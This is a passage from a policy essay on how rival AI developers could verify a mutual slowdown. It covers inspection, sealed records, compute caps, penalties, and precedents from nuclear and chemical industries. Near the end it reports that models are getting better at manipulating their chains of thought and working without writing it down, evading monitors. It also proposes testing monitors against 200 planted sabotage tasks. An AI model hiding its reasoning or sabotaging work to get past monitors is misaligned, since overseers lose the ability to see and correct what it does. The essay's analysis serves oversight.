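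Inspectors can read material on the host's premises and take nothing out. This makes files harder to copy, but an engineer can still remember a good idea. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving only some of the inspectors access, under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. METR has already published conclusions based on private material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, as well as answers to more than two dozen questions.

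The companies would therefore need rules about what jobs inspectors can take after they leave. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. If the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, as Amodei says, many secrets would probably be out of date after an inspector had spent a year away from product work. A year would be too short to protect a promising line of research that takes two years to produce results. A one-year ban would also make good inspectors hard to recruit, unless the inspectorate paid them for the year.

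Limits on how long inspectors serve also have a drawback. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that a seven-year maximum makes it difficult to keep the right mix of technical skills. OPCW member states have responded by letting the organization rehire former inspectors.

A single inspectorate could serve both companies, applying the same standards to each. In its February–March exercise, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. If B trusted the inspectors, it could use a statement like that without seeing A's evidence.

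The drawback is that a thief has to break into only one place. The OPCW suffered an intrusion at its headquarters in December 2021, and it describes later cyberattacks as sophisticated and specifically aimed at its staff. In its report on 2024, it said it still needed €6 million to bring the building's physical security up to the United Nations' minimum standards. An AI inspectorate should expect at least as much attention from attackers. It could reduce the damage from a break-in by keeping a separate team for each company and sharing only the teams' final answers.

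A developer can also seal its records and open them only in a dispute. At the end of each day, A puts its job records through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file into a short digital fingerprint. A keeps the file and gives the inspectors the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal what is in the file. If B questions A's March work several months later, A has to show the inspectors the March records. If A has changed a single digit, the file's fingerprint won't match the one the inspectors hold. The method is common and cheap, but it proves only that A hasn't altered the records since March, and they may have been false to begin with. A and B should also agree that losing a sealed file counts as a breach.

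### Managed access at chemical plants

The chemical treaty combines several of these protections in a procedure called *managed access*. The owner of a site may cover anything irrelevant but must still satisfy the inspectors' concern. American companies worried about losing trade secrets, much as AI developers do now. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists this first among the companies' concerns about the treaty.

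A challenge inspection is the kind that one country demands of another. At a private American plant, it would run as follows, according to the treaty and the guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security:

1. The accusing country names the site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty, which takes a three-quarters majority. The accuser and the accused don't vote.
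2. The US government gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It asks the plant for consent, and seeks a criminal warrant if the plant refuses.
3. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, American officials start recording all vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors take over this job when they reach it. The two sides meanwhile negotiate the boundary of the inspection, but the inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing.
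4. Plant staff give a briefing of up to three hours, in which they can point out what they consider sensitive and irrelevant.
5. The inspection itself lasts up to 84 hours. The hosts may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to whether listed substances are present. They may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to an area.
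6. The inspectors return all records before they leave, unless the hosts agree otherwise. They send a draft of their final report within 20 days.

The hosts can use these measures to limit access, but they then have to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. They might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Suppose A doesn't want to show the code for a job because it contains a new training method. A could offer the job's power records, or let one inspector read the code without taking notes. If neither convinced the inspectors, they would report the job as unresolved.

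The OPCW said in July 2025 that no country had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. It has used other kinds of mission to investigate the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Countries may be reluctant to make a formal accusation that the inspectors might fail to support. AI companies could be reluctant for the same reason, so if inspections took place only after one company accused another, there might never be any.

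Routine inspections don't require an accusation, and they have a much longer record than inspections that do. In 2024, the OPCW inspected 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection. Of the 200, 137 belonged to the broadest category of chemical plant, for which the American guide lists managed access as the norm. The inspectors recorded no uncertainties, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. This is good evidence that private companies can tolerate regular inspections, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a careful cheat, since they took and analyzed samples at only six of the 200 sites.

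An earlier edition of the OPCW confidentiality policy provides for breach investigations and a commission to settle disputes. AI companies would need a similar procedure for suspected leaks. If one company suddenly adopted a method that a rival had kept secret, the rival might suspect the inspectors of leaking it, even if the company's own staff had discovered it.

Managed access suits a chemical plant better than an AI developer for two reasons. A plant can often log off its computers without hiding anything relevant, but an AI developer's computers hold most of the evidence. Officials can also watch for trucks leaving a plant, whereas A could delete a training log in seconds, long before the 108 hours were up. Daily sealing would help a great deal with deletion, because A would have to explain why it no longer had a file that matched the fingerprint.

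### Checking a claim without seeing the data

All these protections require A to trust a person with its secrets. Several research groups are trying to have a computer do the checking instead and reveal only the result.

In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would be ideal. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so A could prove that it had trained a model as declared without showing anyone the code. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that such proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical. It cites a system that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly three hours for each update, and a training run of 100,000 updates would take about 30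 years.

Liu and Sharma propose a much faster check, in which software records a compressed fingerprint of the model at every update, links the fingerprints into a signed chain, and repeats a few randomly chosen updates to confirm that they give the same result. Outsiders can then verify which data went into the model without learning the training method. In tests on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer.

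For rival developers, the main problem is that the software relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify this program. That may be reasonable for academic researchers, the system's intended users, but a frontier developer has far more skill and money to spend on breaking it. The certificate also covers only one training run, so it doesn't rule out that A carried out another.

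Secure enclaves rely on hardware instead. An enclave is a walled-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an enclave repeats some of the training calculations at secret, randomly chosen steps. If its results differ too much from the original ones, it stops the training. Otherwise, it issues a certificate at the end. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check on fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). An enclave recalculates a recorded block of the work and returns only pass or fail.

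An enclave that reports only a pass or a fail would suit inspections between rivals, but enclaves aren't ready for this either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that running a computation inside protected hardware can add substantial overhead, particularly for training. Spot checks avoid much of this overhead by repeating only a small part of the work, but they still depend on the hardware being secure against its owner, which today's AI chips may not be. As an alternative, Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides can physically guard, and Harack and colleagues extend this idea to a data center verified by two states.

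### Certifying a cap without disclosing the totals

Existing methods are enough for a useful certificate. Suppose developers A and B agree that neither will use more than 1.5 × 10^26 operations for training in a quarter, but neither wants the other to know how much it used.

Before the quarter begins, the two companies agree on which operations count as training and choose an inspectorate. They also agree that, about each company, the inspectorate may send the other only one of two statements, "within the cap" or "not certified". Each evening, both companies seal their job records and that day's total. They add a long random number to each file before taking its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone with the fingerprint of a daily total could try every plausible figure until one matched.

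At the end of the quarter, a team visits A, opens the records on site and checks them against the fingerprints. By compute accounting, the team estimates that A performed 3.10 × 10^26 operations. A can prove that 1.78 × 10^26 of these went on serving customers and other permitted work. The team counts everything else as training, including whatever A can't explain:

3.10 × 10^26 − 1.78 × 10^26 = 1.32 × 10^26 operations.

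This is below the cap, so A passes. The team doesn't have to know exactly how much training A did, only that it can't have been more than this.

At B, another team estimates a total of 2.60 × 10^26 operations. B can prove that 1.04 × 10^26 of these were not training, which leaves 1.56 × 10^26, over the cap. According to B's own records, training used only 1.41 × 10^26, but the team can't rely on that figure while so much computing is unexplained. B gets a week to produce more evidence. It finds customer records for another 0.08 × 10^26 operations, which brings the remainder to 1.48 × 10^26, so B passes too.

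The inspectorate then tells each company, at the same time, that the other is within the cap. B learns that A kept its promise to use no more than 1.5 × 10^26 operations for training. Because the companies don't exchange their figures directly, they also avoid possible trouble under competition law.

The certificate depends on accurate measurements. If the team had underestimated A's total by 10%, the true remainder could be as high as 1.63 × 10^26, and A might have broken the cap. The inspectors should therefore add their margin of error to the estimate before comparing it with the cap, so a company with poor records would have to train less to be sure of passing. The certificate also wouldn't cover a hidden cluster.

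Under this procedure, the teams still learn the totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed processor beside each AI chip that would count each of the chip's operations only once and wipe its own secret keys if someone tampered with it. A secure computer could then add up the counts and release only the answer. Until somebody builds such a system and tests it against determined cheats, A and B will each have to trust a few inspectors with the figures.

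## Terms that would bind a second company

Even a trusted inspectorate with perfect records can only report whether a company did what it agreed to do, and can't make it slow down. A mutual agreement needs a *second signatory*, the first rival to join the developer that made the original promise.

If developer A publicly pledges to slow down and later drops the pledge, developer B has no claim against A, because the pledge wasn't made to B in particular and B gave up nothing in return. If both sign an agreement to slow down, B has slowed down in exchange for A's slowdown, so it has standing to complain if A breaks the agreement and a good reason to watch A closely. A would also lose by breaking the agreement, because B could then return to full speed.

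The two companies can also sign a contract. American law generally enforces a promise if the other side gave something in return, and B's own restraint should count. But the contract may violate competition law, and courts don't enforce illegal agreements. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines this problem.

### How rivals answered Anthropic's offer

No two developers have signed a mutual inspection agreement. The closest thing to an invitation was the pledge in Amodei's September essay to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic didn't make the pledge conditional on rivals doing the same, so they could praise it without committing to anything themselves.

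Musk, Altman and Hassabis welcomed the essay within hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct.

As reported, only Altman's reply included a promise. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he wrote "we will do the same" about evaluators with employee-like access. In July he had been warier about the wording, telling reporters "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

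| Company | Reply on 12 September | Outside scrutiny by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promised to do the same | Four assessors, with less access than an employee has |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | The Accord's pledge on auditors |
| xAI | Musk agreed with Amodei | The Accord's pledge on auditors |
| Meta | None in Berkowitz's timeline | The Accord's pledge on auditors |

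Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced embedded evaluators of their own. Google and Meta did let METR assess their internal models earlier in the year, but xAI did not. The leaders of all three companies attended the White House meeting on the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But the Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), so it gives no signatory a claim against another.

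David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. The challenge was fair, although Berkowitz also lists Sacks among those warning that a slowdown would let China catch up. A company that accepted the challenge alone would face that problem.

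### Getting a second company to sign

A could publish a signed agreement that takes effect when a second developer signs it. Neither company has to slow down first, and if nobody joins, A carries on as before. A should also commit to keeping the offer open for, say, six months. In American law, a company can usually withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it, unless someone has paid to keep it open. Without such a commitment, A could enjoy the good publicity and withdraw the offer as soon as B showed interest.

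If A wants more than one rival to join, the agreement can set a threshold of participation that must be met before it takes effect. Imagine five developers with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the group's computing power. A rule requiring any three to sign would let the smallest three bring the agreement into force with 45% of the computing power, while the two largest continued to race. Requiring signatories to hold 75% of the computing power avoids this, but it gives the largest developer a veto, since the other four hold only 70%.

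When a treaty can't take effect until enough countries or particular countries join, holdouts can delay or block it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized ones responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. When the United States refused to join, the protocol came to depend on Russia and didn't take effect until 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and still isn't in force. Developers should therefore make an agreement depend on a particular company joining only if it would be pointless without that company.

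A threshold based on computing power also requires someone to know how much each company has before inspections begin. The companies could report their chip inventories in confidence to the future inspectorate, which could announce only whether the signatories had reached the threshold.

A and B may still be unwilling to accept a cap on training immediately. They could instead take increasingly demanding reciprocal steps, starting each one only after inspectors confirm that both have completed the previous one.

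| Step | What both companies do | What B risks if A cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit the same evaluators to answer the same questions | Staff time and some secrets |
| 2 | Let inspectors count chips and seal job records | More secrets, including its computing totals |
| 3 | Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Two weeks' use of each new model in research |
| 4 | Extend the wait to 60–90 days | Two to three months' use of each new model |
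| 5 | Keep training below an agreed cap | Possibly its place at the frontier |

For the first step, the companies could borrow terms from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its conditions bar developers from owning or governing the evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making payment depend on their findings. They also require evaluators to disclose what access they had. Anthropic likewise says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Two rivals would need to add a condition that evaluators get equal access at both, so that OpenAI could not promise the same access as Anthropic and then provide less.

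The third step copies what Anthropic is already trying on its own. The fourth comes from Amodei's November outline for legislation, under which a government agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

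Small steps limit the damage from a broken promise, but A's compliance with the first four is only weak evidence that it will comply with the fifth, because a company that planned to cheat on the cap would have every reason to comply until then.

### When a third company can catch up

Suppose the two leaders, A and B, sign, and company C, four months behind them, doesn't. If A and B go at half speed while C continues at full speed, C gains half a month on them every month and catches up in eight months. If A and B stop, C catches up in four. It may catch up sooner in either case, since customers and researchers frustrated by the slowdown could move to C.

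A lead-based release clause would free A and B from the limit when C gets too close, say within two months, so that they could speed up enough to stay ahead. The clause makes the agreement much easier to sign, but it also limits what the agreement can achieve. At half speed, A and B would reach the release point after four months, having made two months' worth of progress. At quarter speed, they would reach it after two months and 20 days, having made 20 days' worth. In both cases they would have delayed their progress by two months, which is the part of their lead they were willing to give up.

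The same arithmetic applies to Chinese developers. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead and insist on keeping two months of that lead, they can delay their progress by 4 to 10 months. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei also says the lead over authoritarian countries will limit any slowdown among democracies. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, no agreement among American companies could be enough.

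The clause also needs a way to measure the lead. Inspectors could take the best score by any of C's released models and look up when A or B first had a model that scored as high. But C may have a much better model that it hasn't released. It has a reason to keep such a model secret, because A and B stay slow only as long as C seems far behind. A and B could respond by setting the release point early, though this would shorten the delay further.

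A time limit protects the two companies without requiring any evidence about C. The agreement could lapse after six months unless both renew it, so a mistaken estimate of C's progress would hold them back for six months at most. But both would know when racing might resume and could spend the last weeks preparing for it. They should therefore decide on renewal early, perhaps two months before the agreement expires, and inspections should continue until the end.

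Neither clause should return A and B to unlimited racing. If C comes within two months, they can raise the cap to match C's speed, but no faster. Similarly, the AI Futures Project recommends that, if talks with China fail, the United States go as slowly as possible without losing.

### What would trigger a slowdown

Besides a standing limit, the parties could agree on a trigger, a result that would require them to slow down further. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the beginnings of one in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published six days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are "shared safety bars". These would develop from the companies' own frameworks, and auditors, government agencies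 or international bodies could enforce them.

Under a shared bar, a developer that couldn't show its safety measures were good enough would have to stop scaling. But Pachocki names no test, score or participating company. He also writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He could sincerely support a shared bar despite this, since a company in the assurance game races only because its rivals do.

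Pachocki's essay suggests one thing the bar could measure, which is how well a company can monitor its models' chains of thought. OpenAI relies heavily on this monitoring, and Pachocki reports that it is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Inspectors could test the monitors by secretly instructing a model to sabotage 200 tasks. A company whose monitors caught fewer than 190 would have to stop training more capable models until the monitors improved.

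The number 190 is arbitrary, and a monitor that catches planted sabotage may miss the kind a model comes up with on its own. A monitor that catches exactly 95% of sabotage in the long run would also fail this test by chance about 40% of the time, so the companies should agree on retests in advance. Even so, a dispute about 190 catches would be much easier to settle than one about whether alignment was "sufficient".

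The agreement must also specify who slows down when A fails a test. If only A does, an honest leader can lose its lead by reporting a bad result, so it has a reason to make its tests easy. If both do, A has less to lose by reporting honestly, but its mistake also delays B. As a compromise, both could stop for 30 days, after which B could continue if it passed the same test.

Proposals differ on whether a safety bar should be the main rule. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that developers use for AI research. An advantage of a rule based on assessed risk is that it would give companies a reason to adopt safer methods together, because doing so would lower each company's risk rating. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of algorithms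 that are safer but ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, and the AI Futures Project worries that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it.

A competitor could misuse it too. Two rivals should probably use a cap or waiting period that always applies, with a safety bar as an additional trigger and outsiders to judge the result. They should be very reluctant to add exceptions, even for building defenses against other AI, which Pachocki considers the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. A model that can find security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and an exception for defensive work could cover nearly any training run.

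OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project was safety-conscious and shared its values. The charter defined such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

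OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and neither Altman's reply to Amodei nor Pachocki's essay mentions it. A rival could hardly rely on it, because OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies and the project has no right to the help. The idea still has some appeal because companies that join forces no longer have to race, but they also lose a competitor's motive to find fault with each other.

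### Deciding whether someone broke the agreement

If inspectors report that A may have exceeded the cap, a panel of three arbitrators could decide whether it did. As is common in commercial arbitration, each company would pick one arbitrator and those two would pick the third. At least one should understand AI training well enough to follow the evidence. B shouldn't decide because it may want an excuse to resume racing, and the inspectors shouldn't because they would be ruling on their own work.

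The panel has to work fast. A ruling that took as long as METR's 12-week assessment of Anthropic could use up most of a typical lead between American companies. A and B might agree on this timetable:

1. On day 0, inspectors tell both companies that they have found a serious discrepancy, without revealing technical details to B.
2. By day 7, A explains it or produces more records.
3. By day 10, the panel decides whether to suspend the disputed work while it investigates.
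4. By day 28, the panel rules on whether A broke the agreement and what follows.

A wrongful suspension would delay one of A's projects by up to 18 days. That seems tolerable for a company that had already accepted a slowdown, but the panel should suspend only the disputed job and leave customer services running.

The panel needs several possible responses to a breach. For a minor one, it could keep the offending job suspended and publish the finding. Publishing is easy and may hurt A with recruits, customers and investors. But a published finding is hard to take back, so the panel should publish only after its final ruling.

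For a serious breach, A could forfeit a bond that it had deposited with a bank when it signed, so B wouldn't have to sue for the money. But if B received the whole bond, it would profit from any successful accusation, even a false one. The companies could instead agree to send most of the money to safety research that neither controls and give B only enough to cover its losses.

B could also seek damages, but it would have to prove what it lost because of A's hidden training run, including sales it might have made months later with a model it never trained. Litigating this could be expensive for both companies. None of these payments would compensate members of the public if the hidden model harmed them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from ordinary liability for harm, and obeying a private agreement shouldn't either.

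If company A breaks its limit, the panel could also release company B from its own. This is the most natural response and needs no court, but full release would restart the race and punish everyone else along with A. The panel could instead release B in proportion to the breach. If A exceeded a cap of 5 × 10^25 operations by 2 × 10^25, B could exceed it once by the same amount. B would catch up and the agreement would survive. The panel should release B fully only if A hides a cluster, falsifies records or breaks the cap again.

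### How large the penalty has to be

Let *G* be what A gains by cheating if nobody finds out, *L* what it loses if the inspectors catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. On average, cheating brings A

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

Compliance pays when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. (In the original two-company game, *G* is 1 and *L* is 2, which gives the familiar threshold of one-third for *p*.) For a gain of $10 billion, the required loss depends heavily on the quality of inspection:

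| Chance of detection | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| 80% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion |
| 5% | $190 billion |

Part of the loss can come from B's return to racing. If that would cost A $4 billion, a bond of just over $6 billion is enough at a 50% chance of detection. Long violations are also easier to deter than short ones. If inspectors have an independent 20% chance of catching A each quarter, they have a 59% chance of catching it within a year. The required loss for a scheme that takes a year to pay off is then about $7 billion instead of $40 billion.

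The formula assumes that A gains nothing if the inspectors catch it. If they catch it late and A keeps the full benefit of the forbidden model, the loss has to exceed *G*/*p*, or $20 billion at 50% and $50 billion at 20%. The agreement should therefore make A delete the model or hand it over to the inspectorate, though A's researchers will still remember what they learned from training it.

Large penalties also frighten honest companies. Suppose inspectors have a 2% chance of wrongly convicting a company that obeyed the rules. Honesty then costs 0.02*L* on average, and the condition becomes

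(*p* − 0.02)*L* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

At a 20% chance of detection, *L* must exceed about $44 billion, and an honest company can expect to lose almost $900 million to false convictions in each period the inspectors judge. At a 50% chance, *L* must exceed $10.4 billion, and the expected loss falls to about $200 million. A company could reasonably refuse the first agreement and sign the second.

### Whether a private contract can carry such sums

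Companies sign contracts with penalties in the billions. When its takeover of T-Mobile USA collapsed in 2011, AT&T paid T-Mobile's owner $3 billion in cash and handed over radio spectrum. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November share sale, could probably deposit $10 billion. A $40 billion bond would take about half of what it raised, and a smaller developer couldn't post one.

A deposit costs less than its face value because A gets the money back if it keeps to the terms. If A could earn 10% a year by investing the money in its business and the deposit earns 4%, a $10 billion deposit costs $600 million a year. That is a lot to pay for a promise, but it may be reasonable if A gets a rival's verified restraint in return.

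The law is a more serious obstacle than the money. American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. The deterrence condition multiplies A's gain by the odds of escaping detection, which don't depend on how much B is harmed. If A's cheating costs B about as much as it gains A, a court might enforce a $10 billion payment but strike down one for $40 billion. Calling the payment a forfeited bond may not help, since courts can look past the label.

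Private contracts are therefore most promising when inspectors would catch at least half of all cheating. *L* then doesn't need to exceed *G*, and an honest estimate of B's losses might be enough to deter A. If inspectors would catch only a fifth, the companies need either much better inspection or state-imposed penalties.

No contract can deter a company that expects to win everything. If A believes a hidden model is worth $1 trillion and has a 50% chance of being detected, deterring A would require a $1 trillion loss if it's caught. That is probably more than a court could collect, since a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has. A's executives might also reasonably expect a successful superintelligence project to make the lawsuit irrelevant.

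### Leaving the agreement

Each company will want the right to leave the agreement, and enough warning to react if the other leaves. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as a company needs to restart the work it has stopped. If company B needs eight weeks to restart a large training run and company A can leave with four weeks' notice, A gains up to four weeks by leaving first. In this case, both the limits and the inspections should stay in force for the full eight weeks while B prepares to restart.

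A company could give notice that it is leaving, suspend that notice, and later claim credit for the time already served. North Korea did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only the one remaining day. An agreement between developers should require a company that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

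A company that leaves should also remain liable for earlier breaches. The bank could hold its bond for a year after it leaves, and the panel could keep the power to rule on anything that happened before it left. Otherwise A could cheat, resign and get its bond back before the inspectors had worked through the last quarter's records.

The inspectors would need only a little data for that year. They should keep their certificates and the digital fingerprints of A's job records, while A keeps the sealed records. On the day A leaves, the inspectors would hand back or destroy their copies of code, research plans and staff messages, except for material in an open dispute. The restrictions on inspectors' later jobs also have to outlast the agreement.

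## What other industries show about inspection by peers

AI developers have no record of holding each other to an agreement, but companies in several other industries do. American nuclear operators send staff to inspect each other's plants. Chemical makers jointly promised to clean up their operations but for years did not check each other's compliance. Stockbrokers answer to a private body that can expel them from the business. The largest banks have government examiners rather than peers on their premises, and their example shows what can happen to inspectors who stay for years.

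### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Each utility had good reason to care how the others behaved, since another accident anywhere might have closed all their plants.

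The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more reviewing their findings. They examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watched the operators handle simulated emergencies.

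INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Only the utility concerned received the detailed report, so rivals learned how well a plant was doing but little about how it worked. Sharing grades while withholding the details is a good precedent for the limited certificates that AI inspectors could issue.

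The utilities' mutual insurer can see INPO's ratings and charges highly rated plants less. It would also quickly consider dropping a utility that left INPO. This may be why INPO had never needed to suspend a member, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

Nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and radiation doses and workplace accidents had fallen by a factor of seven. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, describes performance at the end of 2024 as still at record levels. The NRC's public ratings for 2022 put 87 of 93 reactors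 in the top category, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every American operator has always belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Many of INPO's recommendations probably pay for themselves, because a reactor earns more when it runs without interruption. A slowdown in AI, by contrast, would cost a developer money for as long as it lasted. INPO mostly has to correct carelessness, which is easier than making companies give up something they want.

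The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a better test, because its owner did not fix the problems that INPO's inspectors found. From December 1984, the inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The problems continued for more than two years, until the regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. INPO then issued a scathing assessment, which helped to force out the company's leaders in 1988.

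King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one disclosure led to a shutdown. They also cite Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO now accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC hears of any breach of federal rules that INPO discovers.

Regulators may do less, however, once an industry starts inspecting itself. The NRC used to send special teams to examine how plants were managed. It did this ten times in 1981, then cut back to between three and six times a year because INPO was doing something similar, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But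 in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) went much further, arguing that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do its job. If that was true, utilities had less reason to fear the NRC than Rees thought.

NRC and INPO inspectors have also missed problems. In 1984 an NRC team reviewed the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and missed the risk of the equipment failures that later disabled its feedwater system. The NRC responded by inspecting the equipment itself, which is a good argument for letting AI inspectors read logs and code as well as procedures. In 2002, after about two decades of INPO evaluations, the same plant turned out to have serious corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO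 blamed a poor safety culture and called the discovery a defining moment for the industry.

INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. Its officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities defensive and less candid, which is plausible. One example of the difficulty is INPO's goal of halving the number of "consequential events" at plants by 2030. In January 2025, INPO wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later, an INPO executive said in an interview that the industry had beaten its target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true, but the public can't see the data needed to check them.

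### Chemical makers

The chemical industry also began policing itself after a disaster, the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Canadian companies launched a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. According to Nash, who has studied environmental codes, trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers unsafe.

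Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices. A company had to have a program for reducing waste, for example, but chose its own target. It assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

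King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the government's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more harm per pound than others. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. This let them compare how quickly members and non-members improved after the program began.

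Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership made them look like everyone else. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately.

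The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at the members' falling emissions would have thought Responsible Care was a success, and INPO's figures could mislead in the same way.

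A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013 and covering the years up to 2001, found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. However, a companion study found that members had fewer accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion embarrasses every chemical company, while most people never hear about a plant's routine emissions. Peer pressure may work best against failures that everyone can see, so it may work less well against hidden training runs.

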